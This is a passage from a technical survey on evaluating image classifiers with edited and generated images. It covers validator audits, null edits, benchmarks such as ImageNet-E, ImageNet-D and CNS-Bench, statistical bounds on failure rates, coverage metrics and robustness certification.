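In the Goldilocks results, four classifiers still averaged 77% accuracy on ImageNet pictures after one round, so at most about 23% of those pictures were invalid, unless the classifiers often named objects that were missing from the picture. After three rounds the average was 24%, so a much larger share could be invalid. People would need to check a random sample of the final, hardest pictures to find out how much of the drop comes from classifiers getting valid pictures wrong.

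### Human audits and second validators

A person should check a random sample of the accepted images, including those the classifier got right. Testers often inspect only the failures, but doing so can reveal wrong labels and not edits that left the image unchanged. In the green-car example, a person who looked only at the 22 failures would see none of the 27 unchanged pictures.

The size of the sample limits what an audit can show. If a person finds no invalid images in a random sample of 50, the true invalid share could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper bound to 1% requires finding none in a sample of about 300.

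The audit design in *MissingBench-Verified* is a good one to copy. Three people looked at 452 edited photographs and their 452 originals in shuffled order, without knowing which were which. For each photograph, they said whether the part removed in the edit was visible and rated signs of editing from 1 to 5. A fixed rule sent 21 items back for re-editing. One trigger was a rating of 4 or 5 for the edited image from at least two people. In the reported results, nobody marked a removed part as visible in an edited photograph, but the edited photographs still averaged 2.8 for signs of editing, compared with 1.4 for the originals. Even a careful edit can therefore leave traces that might affect a classifier.

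Checking edited images mainly takes up people's time. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) reduces this time by combining several measures of image difference and asking people to label only selected examples. A program is then trained on those labels to check the remaining images. Its average accuracy was at least 12.9% better than that of the other methods tested.

A second automatic validator helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two validators each miss 40% of bad edits, both will miss 16% when their errors are independent, but 40% when they always miss the same edits. Testers should also run every validator on unedited images. Alavi first planned to flag an edit whenever CLIP disagreed with the label, but that rule flagged 2% to 14% of the unedited images, so Alavi changed it to count only disagreements that the edit had caused.

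### Mask checks and null edits

Comparing pixels before and after an edit can confirm that a masked object or its surroundings stayed the same, without relying on a model's output. But it can't show whether the edited part is correct. If the request is to paint a car green, another check has to confirm that the result is green and still a car.

Null edits measure the remaining side effects. They should use the same editor as the real edit and resemble it as closely as possible, apart from the attribute under test.

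| Real edit | Suitable null edit |
|---|---|
| Replace a land background with water | Replace it with different land |
| Make a blue car green | Repaint it in the same blue |
| Paste a cat beside the subject | Paste an irrelevant object of the same size |
| Regenerate from an edited caption | Regenerate from the original caption |
| Change sun to fog | Ask for the same sunny weather |

If the real edit changes 15% of answers and the null edit changes 6%, roughly nine percentage points are due to the attribute. But this comparison doesn't show whether the real edit changed the correct label, and the null edit may not be harmless. Alavi made null edits by repainting the background from a description of what was already there. In the car pictures, this changed the object beside the car in about 68% of cases, compared with 69% to 73% for the real edits. If a classifier relied on that object,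 both kinds of edit would change its answer about equally often, and the comparison would not show that reliance. The validator therefore has to check the null edits too.

### Rejected images

Discarding valid images can bias a test as much as keeping invalid ones. Suppose a classifier fails on 20 of 100 valid edits, and the validator relies on the same shortcut, using the background to identify the bird. The validator may reject ten of those 20 because they show waterbirds on land, but only five of the other 80. The measured failure rate then falls from 20% to 10 in 85, or about 12%.

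Alavi tested a hair-colour classifier that was known to rely on a person's apparent sex. Edits that changed apparent sex did affect the classifier's scores, but in an audit, 11 of 33 accepted edits also appeared to change the hair colour or the person's identity, so this type of edit was dropped. That was reasonable because those 11 images were not clean tests, but it also removed the most direct evidence of the shortcut, which a report on only the remaining edits would have left out.

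Testers should report how many images each check rejected, by type of edit, and run the classifier on the rejected images as well. If the classifier fails much more often on the rejected images than on the accepted ones, a person should look at a sample of the rejected images to see whether they are invalid tests or just difficult ones.

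## Results on fixed benchmarks and on real photographs

A fixed benchmark is a published set of test images. Researchers run every classifier on the same images, so they can compare scores across models and years. The scores depend heavily on how the benchmark's makers chose the images, especially on whether they kept all valid edits or only the ones that caused errors.

### Background, size and position

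Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) built *ImageNet-E* by making 11 edited versions of each of 4,352 ImageNet photographs of animals, for a total of 47,872 images in 373 classes. A diffusion model redrew the background or blended a resized, moved or rotated animal into it. They made backgrounds busier or simpler by raising or lowering the total strength of the image's spatial frequencies, which is high for gravel and low for a clear sky.

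The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points. The seven networks include ResNet-50 but not ConvNeXt-B, a larger and newer network.

| Edit | Average of seven networks | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null edit (noise added and removed) | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Simpler background | 6.2 | 7.3 | 3.8 |
| Busier background | 9.2 | 13.4 | 4.9 |
| Random background | 11.9 | 13.3 | 6.0 |
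| Animal fills 10% of the image | 5.8 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Animal fills 5% of the image | 18.3 | 21.3 | 9.5 |
| Animal fills 5% and is moved | 22.6 | 26.5 | 12.4 |
| Animal rotated | 18.8 | 25.1 | 13.0 |

Simpler backgrounds lowered accuracy too, so clutter can't be the whole explanation. Changing the background may also have removed information that helped the networks classify the image correctly.

The drop reported for position comes mostly from shrinking the animals. The team shrank them to 5% of the image before moving them, and shrinking alone caused a drop of 18.3 points, so moving them added only about four. Shrinking also removes detail, since 5% of a 224 by 224 pixel input, a common size, is a patch of about 50 by 50. Some of these errors therefore come from lost information, which is a different weakness from relying on the background.

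Whether size matters more than background depends on how much each has changed. Accuracy fell less when the animal filled 10% of the image than when the background was random, but it fell more when the animal filled only 5%. A small object on a misleading background may be even harder to classify. *Corner Cases* (2025) builds images to test this combination, placing objects of different sizes on scenes from classes with strong background cues, such as "snorkel" and "bobsled".

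For other attributes, the best evidence comes from the tests in earlier sections. In Yin and colleagues' segmentation tests, colour edits reduced performance less than changes of material, weather or style, although SEFAR's green vehicles are a clear exception. Among the Goldilocks edits, adding another object reduced performance most.

### A benchmark of selected failures

In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion to generate images of 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. They kept only images that four classifiers all misclassified, and people then removed invalid ones. This left 4,835 images: 3,764 with unusual backgrounds, 498 with unusual textures and 573 with unusual materials.

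Before this selection, a large version of CLIP classified 94% to 96% of the images correctly. On the selected images, a smaller version of CLIP that was not used in the selection scored 21.9%, and ResNet-101 scored 12.6%. The low scores come mainly from the selection, since the smaller CLIP scored only 11.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs selected the same way.

The mix of attributes in the final set is also weak evidence of which attribute matters most. Backgrounds account for 78% of the images, but they were 86% of the attributes the team tried. Before selection, CLIP's error rate was 4.2% for backgrounds and about 6% for textures and materials. Textures and materials may therefore have mattered slightly more than backgrounds, although nobody had yet checked those images for wrong labels.

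ImageNet-D is still difficult for standard classifiers. In November 2026, Sivakumar and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 19.7% across eight of them, all based on designs published between 2020 and 2023.

Removing the background helps a great deal. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) cut out the object, placed it on grey and enlarged it, which raised CLIP's accuracy on the background images from 17.6% to 60.4%. But the images had been selected partly by using this version of CLIP, so almost any change to them would probably have raised its score. SigLIP, a newer network of the same kind, reached 78.5% with a method that used the correct label to decide which object to cut out. That result shows what the network can recognise once the right object is isolated, but a deployed system wouldn't have the correct label.

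### Vision-language models as classifiers

Zhang and colleagues also tested models that answer in words. They asked each model to choose between the correct name and the wrong name that CLIP had rated highest, so random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.1% | 72.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 85.8% | 64.8% |
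| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 72.0% |

LLaVA did no better than guessing. LLaVA-1.5 scored 72% and ResNet-101 scored 12.6%, but ResNet-101 had many more classes to choose from. If LLaVA-1.5 recognised some objects and guessed between two options for the rest, it recognised about 44% of them, because 0.44 + 0.56/2 = 0.72.

These models date from 2023 and early 2024. More recent models, including versions of Qwen and Gemma, lost up to 41 points in the Goldilocks question-answering tests, although that method also selects difficult images.

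CLIP also makes errors because of the class names. *From What to How* (2025) found more than 220 failure cases in CLIP models. The models were less affected by shortcuts than linear classifiers, but much worse with text in images and with names that have two meanings, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine. Testers should therefore check that a model interprets the class names correctly before they attribute its errors to an edit.

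A model that generates text may also answer the same question differently from one try to the next. If it has a 97% chance of being right on each of five independent tries, it will get all five right 0.97⁵ = 86% of the time. A tester who asks once about a seed image and once about each of four edited copies would then find at least one error in 14% of cases, even if the edits had no effect. The tester should first ask about the unedited image several times to measure how often the answer changes without any edits.

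### Graded edits

Most edit tests compare an image with no snow to one with some fixed amount of snow. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, made the amount adjustable. For each class and each type of change, they trained a small add-on to Stable Diffusion called a LoRA adapter. The generator's weights then become

θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA

Here θ is the original weights, θ_LoRA is the adapter's weights, and s is the strength of the edit. At s = 0 the generator produces the unedited picture, and higher values add more snow. The adapter is off for the first quarter of the denoising steps, which set most of the layout, so the object roughly keeps its shape and position.

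The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes, six kinds of weather and eight styles, such as cartoon and tattoo. It has 192,168 images, with the changes applied at six strengths. The seed images are also generated. The team tested more than 40 classifiers, and the table gives the percentage accuracy of four of them, averaged over all 14 changes. DINOv2 is a network trained mainly on unlabelled images.

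| Classifier | s = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91 | 90 | 89 | 85 | 80 | 72 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93 | 93 | 92 | 89 | 85 | 79 |
| CLIP, large version | 87 | 87 | 87 | 86 | 85 | 82 |
| DINOv2, large version | 92 | 92 | 92 | 91 | 89 | 86 |

At a strength of 1.0, ConvNeXt-B is five points ahead of CLIP. They are level at 2.0, and CLIP is three points ahead at 2.5. A test at a single strength could therefore favor either model, depending on the strength chosen.

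The attribute also affects whether model rankings change with edit strength. A standard transformer did best at low strengths and worst at high ones for the painting style, but the order stayed the same at every strength for the cartoon style.

Graded edits also give each image a failure point, the lowest strength at which the classifier gets it wrong. A test with heavy snow counts an image that fails in light snow the same as one that fails only in a blizzard, but the first failure is much more serious for a system meant to work in light snow. Failures built up gradually as snow increased, whereas many appeared suddenly at a strength of around 1.5 with the cartoon style. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may have begun to answer "comic book", which is an ImageNet class and arguably a fair answer.

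Using a scale of edit strengths also helps to check the editor. Accuracy hardly changed between strengths of 0 and 0.5, so the adapter did little harm at its weakest setting. A sharp drop there would have suggested that the editing was flawed.

The strength has no physical unit. A value of 2 for fog isn't comparable to a value of 2 for snow, and neither corresponds to a known visibility or depth. Someone would have to match the scale to real weather before a developer could say that a system works in up to five centimetres of snow.

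The strongest edits can destroy the object. In a labelled sample, the team's filter removed 88% of the images where this had happened, along with 12% of valid ones. Based on a user study, an estimated 1% of images in the final benchmark don't show the right class. The filter uses CLIP and DINOv2 to judge whether the object is still recognisable, so it may remove images that these two networks handle poorly, which would inflate their scores.

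This could partly explain why two benchmarks disagree about CLIP. At the highest strength in CNS-Bench, a medium-sized CLIP lost 6 points, while a transformer of the same size trained only on ImageNet lost 18. On ImageNet-E, CLIP lost 19 points on average and a comparable transformer lost 11. The benchmarks also test different attributes. CLIP's training data from the web probably included many paintings, tattoos and snowy scenes, which would help with CNS-Bench but not with the very small animals in ImageNet-E.

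### CounterAnimal

These benchmarks all use generated or edited images, but CounterAnimal, which *SwordBench* (2026) attributes to Wang and colleagues (2024), contains only real photographs. It shows 45 kinds of animal in common and uncommon settings, such as polar bears on snow and on dirt. CLIP models classify the animals reasonably well in common settings and much worse in uncommon ones.

Rubinstein and colleagues tested how much of this gap comes from the background. A large version of CLIP was 15.0 points less accurate on the uncommon photographs. When each animal was placed on plain grey, the gap shrank to 8.5 points, which suggests that the background is not the only cause. They also tried AlphaCLIP, which takes as input the whole photograph and a mask showing where the animal is. Its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points.

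The uncommon photographs are probably harder for other reasons too. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) points out that photographs of birds against the sky usually show them in flight, further away and in a different pose than birds on the ground. It also found duplicates and photographs with no visible animal.

The other 6.5 points are not an exact measure of the background's effect, because Rubinstein and colleagues enlarged each animal after cutting it out, which also reduced differences in distance. AlphaCLIP avoids this problem but still processes the background, so its smaller improvement may understate the background's effect.

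Edited images can separate these causes. *Concept Regions Matter* applies each of its backgrounds to all 33 classes, so no class is tied to one setting. Pose and distance vary with the background in real photographs, and editing may introduce flaws of its own. Because these weaknesses differ, a result found in both kinds of image is much more convincing than a result found in only one.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses CounterAnimal for a stricter test. It trains classifiers on pairs of similar animals, with each animal always in a different setting, such as one on snow and the other on grass, and then tests them on photographs with the settings swapped. A classifier that learned only the setting would get every swapped photograph wrong.

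### Do results on edited images carry over to photographs?

A benchmark of edited images might rank classifiers correctly, identify an attribute that causes errors in photographs, or estimate the failure rate accurately. It can succeed at one of these and fail at the others.

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk made the largest direct comparison in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (October 2026). They captioned 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, had four image generators make new pictures from the captions, and trained 90 networks from 14 families on the generated pictures alone. For each generator, a network's error on new generated pictures predicted its error on real photographs well, with an r² of up to 0.92.

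The two error rates can differ widely even when r² is high. If real error were always 20 points plus 1.5 times the synthetic error, r² would be 1, but a network with 2% error on generated pictures would have 23% on photographs. The 90 networks also ranged from simple designs to modern ones, and it's easier to rank a varied group than to choose between two strong classifiers. The study regenerated whole pictures and trained networks on them, so it is only indirect evidence about edits. The disagreement over CLIP also suggests that a ranking for one attribute may not hold for another.

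The evidence that attribute edits can identify real weaknesses is more varied. SAIA's crosswalk result, for instance, had the same direction in real photographs. Fixing a weakness found with edited images can also improve accuracy on real ones. After ImageNet-E showed that ResNet-50 was sensitive to backgrounds, Li, Chen and colleagues retrained it with randomly replaced backgrounds. Its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.0% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and from 6.5% to 9.4% on the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A.

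Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on a mix of ImageNet photographs and CNS-Bench images. Its accuracy rose from 27.3% to 37.6% on ImageNet-R, a collection of real paintings, sculptures and other renditions, but fell by two percentage points on ordinary photographs. Neither team tested whether adding the same amount of unrelated variety to the training images would have helped as much, so some of the gains may have come from variety in general.

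An attribute that matters for one classifier often matters for others. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorted images by how strongly they showed cues such as a typical background, and measured how much accuracy each class lost on images without those cues. The average correlation of these losses between pairs of models was 0.69. Results from one model can therefore suggest what to test on a new one, but the correlation is too weak for them to replace that testing.

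The evidence is weakest for failure rates. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs from OOD-CV, a collection that includes real images of ten kinds of object in bad weather. The classifier's accuracy on generated weather stayed near 95% up to a strength of 1.5 and then fell, but it remained higher than its accuracy on the real bad-weather photographs. The team thinks this is because the real photographs also differ in quality, size and noise. If so, the edits may measure the effect of weather correctly and still underestimate how often the classifier fails in bad weather.

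The chest X-ray study by Stammel and colleagues is more encouraging, because performance changed in much the same way on edited images as on real images from another scanner. But the study covers only one kind of image and a narrow, well-defined change.

A classifier could also, in principle, behave differently on generated pictures than on real photographs, since Odunlami and colleagues found that a network could tell the two apart almost perfectly. They built a classifier that does this by training it on generated pictures with correct labels and photographs with reversed labels. Its error rate was 0.5% on generated pictures and 99.25% on photographs. Ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a classifier, but no score on generated pictures could rule it out.

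They also prove a guarantee for two-class problems in which scores can't change too abruptly. Each generated picture x that the classifier gets right also covers every image within a distance of

r(x) = min(|f(x)| / L, |f*(x)| / L*)

Here f is the classifier's score, which is positive for one class and negative for the other, and f* is the true log-odds of the classes. L and L* are the maximum rates at which f and f* can change with distance between images. If the score is 2 and can change by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, the picture covers images up to 4 units away, unless the second term is smaller. The classifier's error on photographs exceeds that of the best possible classifier by at most the probability that no generated picture covers a given photograph.

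Nobody knows how quickly the true odds change for real photographs, so a tester can't calculate this bound and has to measure the failure rate on a sample of photographs.

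## Estimating a failure rate from edit tests

A failure rate describes a population, so a tester has to define that population in advance and draw images from it at random. Most edit tests search for failures instead. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as three separate tasks. Searches suit the first task, but *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) warns that they tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest unexplored. If a search returns 500 failing images that all show green lorries, the developer has found one weakness but still doesn't know how often the classifier fails.

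### Defining the population

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so a random sample of German cats and dogs would give 90.7%. Either tester could have reached that figure by weighting the cat and dog results by each animal's share of that population.

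The result of an edit test depends on where the seed images come from, how often the tester makes each edit, which editor and settings the tester uses, and which validator screens the edits. For instance, SEFAR's driving network broke a rule in 39.7% of tests with a green vehicle ahead. If 2% of the vehicles ahead were green in real traffic, and the same failure rate applied there, green vehicles would add about 0.8 percentage points to the network's overall failure rate on that rule.

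A tester can choose difficult images more often and still get a fair estimate of the failure rate, provided that the chance of selecting each image is known. Suppose 2% of the images in use show snow, and a classifier fails on 20% of those and 1% of the rest. Its failure rate in use is 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.38%. In a test with 500 snowy images and 500 others, it would fail about 105 times, or 10.5%. Weighting the two groups by their real shares brings the estimate back to 1.38%, and the developer also has about 100 failures in snow to study. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) and *DeepSample* (2024) present more elaborate methods for both estimating the failure rate and finding failures. This correction can't be applied to the Goldilocks results, because nobody knows what share of ordinary edits each "hardest picture" represents.

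Wiesbrock's solution is to add probabilities to the operational design domain. An expert states how common each value of an attribute is and how the attributes depend on each other, and a program calculates the probability of each combination of values. The tester then draws test cases from this model. Wiesbrock reports that even rough models gave better estimates than choosing combinations systematically. The estimate still depends on the expert's probabilities, so a wrong guess about how often it snows produces a wrong failure rate.

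### Pairs, repeated edits and many attributes

Each seed image and its edited copy form a pair, and the tester should analyse the difference within each pair. Let dᵢ be 1 if the classifier was right on seed i and wrong on its copy, −1 if the reverse happened, and 0 otherwise. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error of the average difference d̄ over n pairs, a formula that works equally well for images:

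SE = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

In the earlier example of 100 pairs, 12 right answers became wrong and 7 wrong answers became right, so accuracy fell by 5 points. The standard error of that change is 4.4 points, compared with 5.9 if the tester treats the two sets of images as unrelated. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from a gain of 3.5 points to a loss of 13.5, so 100 pairs are too few to show that the edit did harm. With 1,000 pairs in the same proportions, the interval would run from a loss of 2.3 points to a loss of 7.7. The same method can be used to compare a real edit with a null edit of the same seed.

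The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, which is false when a tester makes several edits of one seed. In the *DILLEMA* test, for example, the five new versions of each image gave such similar results that they provided about as much information as 1.5 independent tests.

SEFAR made ten edits of each of 100 seeds. If all 1,000 tests were independent, the 39.7% failure rate for green vehicles would have a margin of error of 3 points. If the ten edits of a seed always gave the same result, the sample would effectively be 100 tests, and the margin would be nearly 10 points. The true margin lies between the two. Blue vehicles had a failure rate of 11.3%, and in either case the difference is too large to be explained by sampling error alone.

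*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for this problem, which account for how closely the results within each group agree. When every seed has the same number of edits, a simple equivalent is to compute the share of failed edits for each seed and treat those shares as the data. A tester with plenty of seeds can avoid the problem by making one randomly chosen edit of each.

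Testing many attributes makes it likely that some will seem to matter by chance. Alavi uses Holm's correction to limit this risk. For each attribute, the tester computes a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the attribute had no effect. The tester then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. For five attributes, the smallest must be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4, and so on, and the tester stops at the first that fails.

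If the five p-values are 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.040 and 0.300, four attributes seem to matter before the correction. Only the first two still do after it, because the third p-value, 0.020, is above its limit of 0.0167.

### An upper bound that allows for validator errors

Alavi turns the earlier inequality, in which error on edited images is at most the error on the seeds plus the flip rate, into a bound that a tester can calculate from samples, even with an imperfect validator:

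E ≤ e + s + the largest value, over edit types t, of (cₜ + sₜ) / (1 − bₜ)

Here E is the classifier's true error rate on validly edited images, and e is its observed error rate on ordinary ones. For each edit type, cₜ is the share of accepted edits that changed the prediction, and bₜ is an upper limit on the share of accepted edits that are false accepts. People find bₜ by auditing a random sample. The sampling terms are

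s = √( ln(3/α) / 2n ) and sₜ = √( ln(3k/α) / 2nₜ )

where n is the number of ordinary images, nₜ is the number of accepted edits of type t, k is the number of edit types, and α is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The 3 divides that chance between the ordinary images, the edits and the audits, and the k divides it again between edit types.

Dividing by 1 − bₜ covers the worst case, in which no false accept changed the prediction. If 5 of 100 accepted edits changed the prediction and 6 of the 100 were false accepts, all 5 changes might have come from the 94 valid edits, which would make the failure rate 5.3%.

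Suppose a tester wants 95% confidence for three edit types. The classifier gets 2% of 10,000 ordinary images wrong. For each type, it changes its prediction on 5% of 2,000 accepted edits, and an audit finds 4 bad edits in 200. The observed false-accept rate is 2%, but the upper limit at the required confidence is about 6.1%. The bound is then

2.0% + 1.43% + (5.0% + 3.60%) / (1 − 0.061) ≈ 12.6%

| Part of the bound | Percentage points |
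|---|---|
| Error on ordinary images | 2.0 |
| Sampling term for ordinary images | 1.4 |
| Changed predictions | 5.0 |
| Sampling term for changed predictions | 3.6 |
| Correction for false accepts | 0.6 |
| Total | 12.6 |

The term for the edits accounts for 9.2 of the bound's 12.6 percentage points, and much of that comes from the limited sample. With 20,000 accepted edits of each type instead of 2,000, the bound would fall to about 10.0%. An audit ten times larger that again found 2% bad edits would lower the bound only to 12.3%.

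Changing the formula would lower the bound more than improving the audit would. The sampling terms come from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a 5% rate the same margin as a 50% rate, although rates near zero vary much less from sample to sample. Alavi already uses exact binomial limits for the audit, and using them for the other two quantities would lower the bound to about 9.1% with no extra data.

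### When the audited bound holds

The bound holds only if validation does not depend on image content, so that the seeds behind the valid accepted edits are a representative sample of all seeds. A validator that rejects most edits of small birds breaks this condition. If the classifier also often misclassifies small birds, the bound may be too low. In an extreme case, a validator accepts only edits of images that the classifier gets wrong, and the edits never change the prediction. The error on accepted edits is then 100%, but the bound stays close to the ordinary error rate.

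Alavi also simulated a validator that tended to reject valid edits that changed the prediction. When it rejected 90% of them, the bound failed in 98% of runs. When it rejected half, the bound never failed, probably because it was loose enough to hold despite the bias.

The tester may use only one edit of each seed, and must choose the classifier and edit types without looking at the images used to calculate the bound. The audit must be new, and the auditors must make no mistakes. The last condition is hard to meet because people often disagree about edited images.

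The result applies to any mixture of the tested edits, but not to two edits made to the same image. In one simulation, reversing one shortcut changed 24% of predictions and reversing another changed 19.5%. Adding these to the ordinary error of 8.5% gives 52%, but the classifier was wrong on every image when both shortcuts were reversed, which is possible under the additive model of the margin.

Alavi calculated the bound for classifiers retrained on bird photographs with random backgrounds and watermarks. It held in every case but was loose, at 7.8% to 8.9% compared with measured error rates of 1.6% to 1.8%. The two sampling terms, 2.7 and 2.9 points, accounted for most of the gap. The audits of 50 edits found no bad ones, but with so small a sample, the upper bound on the false-accept rate was still 9.1%.

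For classifiers without this retraining, the bound for background edits was 13.6% to 14.9%, and the measured error rate was 5.5% to 6.0%. But these classifiers misclassified about a third of birds when the background and watermark were both misleading. Each edit used a randomly chosen type of background, so about half kept the original type. None also changed the watermark. Someone who treated 14.9% as a limit on the classifier's error in unusual scenes would badly underestimate that error.

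### Rare failures

If a classifier's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes all n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance of passing 3,000 tests is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. With no failures in n tests, this upper limit is about 3/n, so showing that a classifier fails on fewer than one in a million images would take about three million tests without a failure. A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the limit to about 0.16%.

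The limit applies only to the seeds and edits the tester sampled. If none of the 3,000 images showed snow, the result provides no evidence about snow. The tests must also be independent, so ten edits of each of 300 seeds might support a limit no lower than 1%.

Alavi's bound is unsuitable for failures this rare. In the three-edit example, reducing its first sampling term alone to 0.1% would take about two million ordinary images, because Hoeffding's inequality does not get tighter when few errors are observed.

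Generating three million edits with an editor that charges 1.5 cents per image would cost $45,000, which a car maker could afford. Checking the images is harder. If 1% of them have the wrong label, even a perfect classifier will seem to fail 30 of every 3,000 tests. People could inspect all the apparent failures and discard invalid images. These reviewers should not see the classifier's answers, and the set they inspect should include images that it passed, because otherwise they may excuse real failures.

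Importance sampling can estimate very small failure rates with fewer tests. The tester samples more often where failures seem likely, then gives those results less weight to correct for the oversampling. Suppose snow at dusk makes up 0.1% of use, and the classifier fails on 20% of those images and on nothing else. Its failure rate is then 0.02%, so 3,000 random tests would probably include no failures. If half of the tests show snow at dusk instead, about 300 will fail, and weighting them correctly gives an estimate close to 0.02%.

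But the other 1,500 tests have to represent the remaining 99.9% of use. Even with no failures among them, the failure rate there could be as high as 0.2%, ten times the estimate. Importance sampling can therefore measure a suspected weakness precisely without ruling out weaknesses that testers didn't suspect. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) notes that estimating the probability of failure also produces a range of failures, so testers don't need a separate search for examples.

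### Combinatorial coverage

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) and *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) define t-way combinatorial coverage as the share of valid combinations of t attribute values that appear in a test set. For t = 2, "snow and night" is covered if at least one image shows both.

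The number of complete combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes, but the numbers of pairs and triples grow much more slowly. The table assumes that each attribute has five values.

| Attributes | Complete combinations | Pairs of values | Triples of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | 250 | 1,250 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 1,125 | 15,000 |
| 20 | 95 trillion | 4,750 | 142,500 |

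One image with ten attributes covers 45 pairs and 120 triples of attribute values, so a small, well-chosen set of images can cover every possible pair and triple. Constraints slightly reduce the number of combinations to cover. In an example from *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), two of the 36 possible combinations violate the constraints, leaving 34.

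Tests with full coverage can still miss many failures. To count combinations, the tester has to divide continuous attributes such as fog density into a few levels, and a classifier might pass at those levels but fail between them. Two-way coverage can also miss failures that depend on three attributes.

Coverage doesn't measure the failure rate either. One image is enough to cover a pair, but passing one test rules out only failure rates above 95% for that pair, at 95% confidence. A set chosen for coverage also includes rare and common combinations in roughly equal numbers, so its overall failure rate doesn't match the rate in use.

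A test set therefore needs both coverage and representative sampling. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes a method that checks for both in aircraft systems, following objectives from the European aviation regulator, EASA. The method first checks whether the data reflect the distribution of conditions in use, then whether they include the required combinations of conditions. The order matters because adding data to correct the distribution changes which combinations are present.

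### Proofs over a range of edits

Formal certification tries to prove that a classifier's answer stays the same for every edit in a defined range, including untested ones. This is easiest when a formula describes the edit. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) adds layers to the front of a network. These layers change the image's hue, saturation, lightness, brightness, contrast or rotation according to a setting. A verification program then calculates limits on the network's scores over a range of settings. If the limits guarantee that the correct class always has the highest score, no setting in that range can change the prediction.

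Randomised smoothing uses a vote instead. A program makes many copies of an image, changes each by a random amount, and takes the classifier's most common answer. Suppose the change is an amount added to the brightness, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the winning class would get at least a share p of the votes, with p above one half, it keeps winning for any brightness change up to

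r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.9, r is 0.2 × 1.28, or about 0.26. Because the program estimates p from a finite number of copies, the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. It also covers only the voting classifier, not the original one.

Rotation is harder because the program has to calculate new pixel values between the old ones. *TSS* (2020) discusses the errors that this interpolation introduces. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports certifying 50% of images from a version of ImageNet with fewer classes against rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. *GSmooth* (2022) extends certification to zoom blur and pixelation, with lower certified accuracy than for simpler changes. *General Lipschitz* (2023) extends it to some combinations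 of changes.

No simple formula describes a change such as turning a saloon car into a lorry, so *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) takes the range of changes from data. For each image, the method finds 500 similar ones, calculates the directions in which they vary, and adds random changes along those directions before the vote. On a smile detector with σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 92%, compared with 45% for equal noise in every pixel. The comparison probably favours the new method, because the same σ is likely to produce less noise overall when it follows natural variation. Each figure also comes from only 100 test images, so the 92% has a 95% interval of about 85% to 96%.

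The certified changes are small. With the 100 noisy copies that Niazi and colleagues used, r can be at most 1.5, even at their highest noise setting, σ = 1. In the same units, each of the 500 similar images lies about 22 from their average. The guarantee covers small steps toward other photographs but generally doesn't come close to reaching them. It also assumes that the noise stays the same as the image changes. If a user submitted the changed image as a new input, the method would find different neighbours and use different noise, which the proof doesn't cover.

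Other methods use a generator to represent the edits. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) trains a variational autoencoder, which compresses images into short codes and turns codes back into images. It then verifies a driving controller over whole regions of these codes, with a separate autoencoder for brightness and for motion blur. For a classifier, a proof of this kind has the form

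N(G(z)) = y, for every code z in the region Z

where G is the generator, N is the classifier and y is the label. This covers infinitely many images, which no sample could do.

Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, need no generator because they work with CLIP's internal representation of an image. Two prompts, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", define the direction of change. As the representation moves in that direction by an angle φ, the difference between any two class scores is

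A cos φ + B sin φ + C

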